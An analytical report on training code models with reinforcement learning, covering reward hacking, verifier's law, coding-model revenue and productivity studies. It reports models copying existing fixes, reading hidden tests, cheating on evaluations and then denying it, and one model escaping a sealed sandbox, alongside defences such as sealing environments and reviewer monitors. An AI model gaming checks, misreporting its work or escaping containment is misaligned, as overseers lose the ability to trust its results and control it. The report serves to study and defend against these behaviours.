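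Sealing the environment removes the existing fix so that a model can't copy it. Gui cites a report by Cursor that one leading model had recovered the existing fix in most of its successful attempts, and that its score dropped substantially once Cursor sealed the project history and the web. Sealing also helps in training, because searching for the fix no longer earns a reward.

Fixing every weakness in an environment is difficult. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* often found more weaknesses in a task after repairing one, so it recommends repeating the search after every repair. A capable model may also find a weakness nobody knew about. Anthropic cites a disclosure by OpenAI that its own models had used an unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed sandbox during an evaluation.

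Clearer instructions take almost no effort and work surprisingly well for some models. Roth and colleagues varied a single instruction while leaving the answers within reach. Without a warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the answers in 34.5% of tasks. A general request to avoid unintended solutions lowered this to 15.9%, a warning about an information leak to 5.7%, and an instruction not to read solutions or tests to zero. The general request instead raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate from 47.7% to 59.8%, and the model still opened the answers in 16.3% of tasks when the instruction banned the exact folder.

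Part of the improvement may come from removing an ambiguity, since the folder's note described its contents but didn't forbid reading them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. Roth's benchmark counts this as a hack, though many users would be satisfied with the disclosure. A more serious limitation is that a developer can name only the shortcuts it already knows about. This makes the general request the realistic case, and it roughly halved GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking rate.

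The remaining defence is to review how the model got its result, as the Qwen monitor does, but reviewers miss many hacks. Deshpande and colleagues collected 517 rollouts, about half with a reward hack, and asked language models to identify the hacks. The best model in January 2026, GPT-5.2, had a detection score (F1) of 45% when it judged each rollout alone and 63% when it could compare several. That suggests a reviewer should see a whole group of attempts at once, which GRPO already produces. Models had the most trouble with hacks they could recognize only by understanding what the code was supposed to do. The rollouts were synthetic, and newer models may do better.

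Human reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about an environment as false alarms, which left it in training too long. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month, rebuilt the system and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Each flagged environment had to be repaired before it could return to use.

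Review also has less effect if other agents have already seen the cheat. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. A developer who runs agents in teams would do better to remove a rejected cheat from the shared record than to leave it there with a label.

### Whether any fixed reward can last

The Qwen team argues that no fixed reward function can remain effective as models improve. A stronger model finds weaknesses that a weaker one could not, so the verifier has to improve too. The team had to add new patterns to its own monitor throughout training, and a model can also learn to exploit a verifier that changes the reward. The team's static judges for web pages, for example, ended up rewarding length.

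The newest models don't cheat the most in Gray Swan's tests, so this explanation is incomplete. GPT-6.2 Astra is among the most capable models available and has the lowest cheating rate. The rate fell from 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash to 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, although the two models may differ in size. Gui notes that people had reported reward hacking by earlier Claude models and considers the problem resolved in recent ones.

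It is too strong to say that the problem of models cheating on tasks is resolved. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. Benchmarks also differ widely, so a low cheating rate on one is weak evidence about the others.

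Lower rates of cheating don't contradict the Qwen team's view, because Anthropic attributes the better behavior of its released models largely to the monitoring and reward repairs it carried out that spring. Its experience fits a cycle in which rewards fail, developers repair them, and cheating becomes rarer for a while.

A few training runs on the team's own models are not enough to support its stronger claim that reward hacking is inevitable under sustained training. The risk of cheating also depends on the task. Weak tests did little harm to Zhang's small model, which wrote short functions and had no files to search or grading software to alter. An agent that works for hundreds of steps on a real computer has far more to exploit, and developers increasingly train models on such tasks.

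## Why programming came first: cheap checking and high value

Developers keep training models on programming despite all these ways to cheat, because a machine can check programs easily and customers pay a lot for working ones. Mathematics is also easy to check, but customers pay less for it. Code and mathematics were the first subjects for this kind of training, and one researcher told Barber and Denain that they still have the most training environments. Another interviewee thought math might be shrinking as a training subject, and another said that training on it carries over less well to other abilities.

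### What programming offers

Reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, and training one to imitate public code could achieve that. Few other professions publish as much of their finished work as programmers do. Doctors and lawyers also write a lot, but most of it is confidential.

Programmers had also already written many of the checks for their own use, so model developers could turn hundreds of thousands of merged fixes into training tasks.

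Running a program takes little time. *HARDTESTGEN* reported 5.1 seconds per program. At that rate, checking the roughly 786,000 programs in one of Li's training runs would take about 1,100 processor-hours, or a little over an hour on 1,000 processors.

Execution is also repeatable because every container starts from the same files. If one attempt deletes half the project, the next still starts with all of it. A model that practiced on a company's live payroll would get one try, and its mistakes would affect employees' pay.

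Finally, programming consists almost entirely of text. A language model can read and write bug reports, code, error messages and tests, so training can closely resemble the job itself. Training for other office work requires replicas of the websites and software people use. Barber and Denain cite a price of about $20,000 for a replica of a website, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. Another complained that many of these replicas are too buggy to be useful, a problem that a copied repository avoids because it is the real project.

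Checks that take little effort remain useful after training. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) sorts tasks by how hard they are to verify and classes code and mathematics as easy. It attributes much of the recent progress in both to agents that write something, check it and try again until the result is satisfactory.

### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei generalized from this advantage in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025). A sudoku takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check. For other tasks the difference is small or reversed. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it.

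Verifier's law holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei adds that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. He lists five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can be checked at the same time.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
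5. The check can rank many solutions to one problem, and not just accept or reject them.

Wei gives a new diet, such as eating only bison and broccoli, as one example of a task that is hard to verify. Anyone can propose such a diet in a second, but finding out whether it is healthy takes years. The table compares it with the `median` task.

| Condition | Writing `median` | Inventing a healthy diet |
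|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Mostly, though people may differ on cases the specification leaves open | People disagree on whether weight, lifespan or comfort matters most |
| Speed | Well under a second | Years |
| Many checks at once | Thousands of containers | Each diet needs its own group of volunteers |
| Low noise | Depends on the tests, since E passes all four | Volunteers break the diet and differ in other habits |
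| Ranking | Poor for correctness, good for running time | Possible, for example by average blood pressure |

The diet does surprisingly well on the fifth condition. It fails mainly on time and scale, and no change to the reward formula can fix either.

Code meets the conditions largely because somebody wrote tests in advance. Wei points out that checking code by reading it is tedious, while good test cases make each check quick. Suppose a programmer spends an hour writing tests, and each run takes 5 seconds. Spread over 10,000 attempts, that hour adds about a third of a second to each. A person who spent five minutes reading each attempt would need 833 hours.

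Most coding benchmarks don't meet the fifth condition, because they only pass or fail a program. Wei suggests averaging the results over many problems. The average gives a smooth score for a model, but it can't rank two failed attempts at the same problem, which is the comparison GRPO needs. Still, this condition seems less important than the others for code, since a binary reward did no worse overall than the pass rate in Li's experiments.

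DeepSeek-R1 gained far more on contest problems with quick tests than on repository tasks with slow tests, which gives some support for the second condition.

Wei's own evidence is weaker. He notes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far, but he also says that benchmarks without the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. If so, few well-known benchmarks could have shown the law to be false. The essay also doesn't define a unit of verifiability, so nobody can test whether the relationship is proportional.

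The success of code models also has more than one possible cause. Codex learned a good deal by imitating public code, without any reward from tests, so verifier's law is best treated as a rule of thumb for where reinforcement learning is likely to work well.

### When checking is the hard part

Checking is sometimes harder than making. Writing a program that eventually stops is easy, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it stops. Multiplying two large primes is quick, but confirming that a given number is the product of exactly two primes can require factoring it, which may be extremely slow.

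A good reply to both examples is that the person who asked for the work can demand something easy to check, such as a program without loops, or the two primes along with their product. If the answer is too hard to check, they can send it back. Proof checkers, for example, accept a program only if it comes with enough information to verify it.

The reply is weaker when the claim is that nothing is wrong. A successful attack proves that a program has a security hole, but a thousand failed attacks don't prove that it has none. Tests have the same limitation, and training makes it worse by reinforcing whatever the verifier accepts.

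This is consistent with Wei, who himself gives examples of tasks that are hard to verify, but it means that "programming" is too broad a category for his law. A short function with good tests meets the law's conditions, but a whole application may not. Wei says that any layperson can quickly check whether a website like Instagram works. They can check that photos appear, but not whether the site keeps passwords safe or can handle a million visitors.

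*The Verification Horizon*, by the Qwen team, argues that for coding agents, checking a complex program is now harder than generating one, the reverse of the usual situation. It says a good verifier must be cheap enough to use at scale, reflect what the user wanted, and withstand a model that is learning to exploit it. Unit tests are cheap and fairly hard to exploit, but they check only a small part of what the user wanted. Language-model judges cover more of it and are also cheap, but a stronger model can learn to fool them. Human experts judge what the user wanted well and are hard to exploit, but they cost too much to use for training.

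The claim is plausible for large tasks, although the paper doesn't compare the effort of checking with the effort of writing. It also fits verifier's law, if that law is roughly right, because models would improve first on whatever is easy to check and leave the work that is hard to check. Barber and Denain's interviewees described the same shift, with training tasks moving beyond "make these tests pass" toward realistic jobs with project-management tools and code editors. A test suite gives the same reward to every solution that passes, but one researcher said that some of the many passing solutions make better design decisions than others.

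Even basic facts are harder to establish for large projects. *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) stresses the importance of independent evaluation, which a four-line function with a good test suite would not need.

In November 2026 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. This is close to Wei's own prediction of a jagged edge, with AI much better at tasks that are easy to verify. The disagreement is about how far progress in programming predicts progress elsewhere. If easy checking is a major cause of that progress, success on contest problems is weak evidence of progress in management, policy or research strategy. Part of the gap may also reflect the difficulty of measuring improvement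 where nobody can score the work reliably.

### What customers pay

Developers could train models to write code because code is easy to check, but they spend so much on this training because code is also valuable. Sudoku solutions are even easier to check, but they have little commercial value.

The best recent evidence on sales comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US companies file before offering shares to the public. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Revenue for all of 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone,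 but considers that quarter's growth of 45% disappointing by the company's standards.

These totals cover everything Anthropic sells. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that the filing credits Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with changing what the market thought an AI system could do. He also reports that business users who don't write code spend an average of less than $75 a month, while 11,900 customers exceed $100,000. These figures suggest that programmers and companies building software on Claude account for much of the revenue, but their share can't be calculated without knowing how many users of each kind there are.

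Anthropic gave a more direct figure in its February 2026 funding announcement. Claude Code's annualized revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was over $2.5 billion, about 18% of the company's $14 billion. Coding's real share was higher, because this figure excludes revenue from other companies that pay to use Claude in their coding tools.

Programmers at AI companies were among the first users of coding models. Claude Code began as a side project by an Anthropic employee, Boris Cherny. Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026) reports that so many colleagues started using it that the chief executive asked whether Cherny was forcing them to. An AI company that builds a tool for programmers can get quick, expert feedback from its own staff, which it wouldn't get on a tool for nurses or accountants.

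Other coding products grew quickly. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors in July 2024 that GitHub Copilot was already a larger business than all of GitHub had been when Microsoft bought it in 2018. CNBC reported in November 2025 that Cursor had passed $1 billion in annualized revenue. Adding such figures together would overstate the market, because Cursor pays Anthropic and other developers for models, so that money would be counted twice.

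Revenue doesn't measure how much customers benefit. According to the S-1, Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. A customer who runs the same number of tasks gets the same work for less, and Anthropic's revenue from that customer falls by about 40%. That revenue recovers only if the customer runs about 67% more tasks.

Revenue is an even worse measure of benefit to society. Nolan reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found were violating its usage policies, and those sales count toward the total like any others. A free open model that helps a hospital fix its software adds nothing to anyone's sales. Revenue also doesn't account for the work imposed on people outside the transaction, such as volunteer maintainers who have to review patches that pass the tests but aren't fit to merge.

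### What a training task is worth

With sales of this size, developers can afford to pay well for training tasks. In early 2026, Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted prices of $200 to $2,000 per task. In rare cases, an especially complex software task could cost $20,000. Contracts often ran to six or seven figures per quarter, and buyers paid four to five times as much for exclusive use. Barber and Denain also cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments within a year. At $2,000 each, that would buy 500,000 tasks, though not all would be for programming.

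The usual argument for paying so much is that the computing costs more than the task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, explain the $2,400 estimate from Mechanize, their company. They assume that one attempt uses 500,000 tokens, that tokens cost $15 per million, and that the model makes 64 attempts at each task:

500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 × 64 = $480.

They then assume that a developer uses each task in five training runs, which gives $2,400 per task. A developer spending that much has little reason to save a few hundred dollars on the task's quality.

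Mechanize's estimate was a forecast. When the company published it in August 2025, attempts averaged about 100,000 tokens in its experience, which gives $480 over five runs. It expected attempts to become five times as long within a year. Mechanize also sells training tasks, so it benefits if developers believe expensive tasks are worth buying.

Two of the assumptions probably raise the figure. First, the $15 was the retail price for Grok 4, a model from xAI. Erdil and colleagues use it because a company could sell the same computing power to customers, but that holds only if enough customers want to buy it at that price. Second, many developers use fewer attempts per task. With 16, the total would be $600.

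Whether expensive tasks are worth the money depends on the computing cost. Suppose a cheap task costs $200 and is defective 30% of the time, while a carefully made one costs $1,000 and is defective 5% of the time. Dividing the total cost per task by the share of tasks that are sound gives the cost of each sound task.

| Computing cost per task | Cheap tasks | Careful tasks |
|---|---|---|
| $2,400 | $3,714 | $3,579 |
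| $600 | $1,143 | $1,684 |

At $2,400, the careful tasks are slightly cheaper overall. At $600, the cheap ones cost much less. The calculation leaves out two factors. A defective task harms the model, which favors careful tasks, but it might be spotted early and dropped, which favors cheap ones.

Programming also has a third option that most fields lack, which is to generate tasks automatically. SWE-smith's automated method produced tasks that cost less than three cents each. Erdil and colleagues predicted that developers would move away from such mass production and soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. A few months later, Barber and Denain heard of prices that were mostly lower than that, and Qwen was still building tasks by the hundred thousand. Developers seem to use both mass-produced tasks and more expensive ones.

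AI developers are now applying the same reasoning to other work. Several interviewees expected rapid growth in tasks such as filing expense reports or updating customer records. One founder said that developers look for work that is both valuable and quantifiable, and that routine office work comes next on both counts.

### Whether programmers get more done

Customers could be paying for a tool that doesn't make them faster. The best-known evidence that this can happen is a METR trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in large projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. The programmers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed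 it had cut their time by 20%.

Earlier trials found productivity gains. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server, and those with GitHub Copilot finished 55.8% faster (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023). *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined experiments with 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Access to an AI assistant raised the number of completed pull requests by about 26%, and less experienced programmers gained more. Researchers at Microsoft or GitHub, which sell Copilot, co-wrote both papers.

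These results can all be right. A web server is a standard exercise, with thousands of public examples for a model to imitate. METR's programmers knew their own projects better than the AI did, and those projects had high standards that no test suite fully captured. The studies also measured different things. A programmer can complete more pull requests by splitting the same work into smaller pieces, while METR timed tasks that programmers had defined in advance.

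METR tried to repeat its trial with newer tools, but reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) that the method no longer worked well. Programmers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. But many programmers avoided the study or withheld some tasks because they didn't want to work without AI. The missing tasks were probably those where AI helps most, so METR believes the true gain was larger.

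All these trials used tools much weaker than those on sale at the end of 2026, so none gives a reliable figure for the present. The lasting result may be that METR's first group misjudged how the tools affected their working time by almost 40 percentage points. That is a reason to distrust surveys that ask programmers how much time they save.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Some projects in 2026 were so large, and completed so quickly, that small errors in timing them don't matter. Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, consisted of about 535,000 lines of code in the language Zig. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) how Claude translated it into Rust in 11 days, supervised by one engineer.

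One person could not have checked all 535,000 lines by reading them. At a brisk 500 lines an hour, that would take 1,070 hours, and 11 days have only 264. Most of the checking must have been automatic. Bun was unusually well suited to this because many of its tests are JavaScript or TypeScript programs that Bun itself runs. They don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so the same tests could check both versions. Rust's compiler also catches errors that Zig's doesn't, especially memory errors.

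A rewrite also largely removes the oracle problem, because the old program can supply the expected output for any new input. The old program is a nearly complete specification, including for behavior that nobody wrote down. But if it has a bug like candidate C's, a faithful translation will keep the bug.

Bun therefore shows what models can do when the checks already exist. It's weak evidence of how fast they can build something new, and the speed doesn't show how easy the new code will be to maintain. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it bought Bun in December 2025.

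### Code that speeds up AI research

AI developers have another reason to invest in programming besides sales, since much of their own work is programming. Researchers write the software that trains models, prepares data and runs experiments, so a better code model can help build the next one. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's S-1 as making this the core of the company's business plan and using "closing the loop" to mean AI that improves AI. By his account, the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

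Code models already help to train later models in modest ways. Coding agents installed the projects in SWE-rebench V2 and wrote the grading scripts in SWE-Universe, and later models trained on the resulting tasks. AlphaEvolve shortened a Gemini training run by 1%.

In June 2026, Ghosh reported Anthropic's claim that Claude was writing more than 80% of the new production code the company merged (*80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic*, 2026). By September, Anthropic's figure was over 90% (TecStudio, *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior*, 2026).

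TecStudio's headline also gives a 45-fold rise in productivity, but the figure refers to the amount of code per engineer, which is a poor measure of output. Candidate D takes six lines, while a version that calls Python's statistics module does the same job in three, including the import. An engineer who merges D adds twice as much code for the same result. Longer code also takes more effort to maintain, so some of the increase may be a drawback.

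Even a genuine 45-fold speedup in writing code would speed up research by much less. If, for example, writing code takes 40% of a project's time, and the rest goes to waiting for experiments, interpreting them and deciding what to try next, then by Amdahl's law the total time falls by 39% and the project finishes about 1.6 times as fast. The speedup would be larger if models also took over some of the other work.

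Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic estimated Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026. The figure for February was under 1%. A rise that steep probably reflects a real change, but the exact level is uncertain because Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings and people still supervised the work.

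Verifier's law suggests that AI research will speed up first where results can be measured quickly. Kernel speed and prediction error can be measured within minutes or hours, so a model can practice improving them much as it practices contest problems. It may take months and an expensive training run to find out whether a new research direction was worth pursuing.
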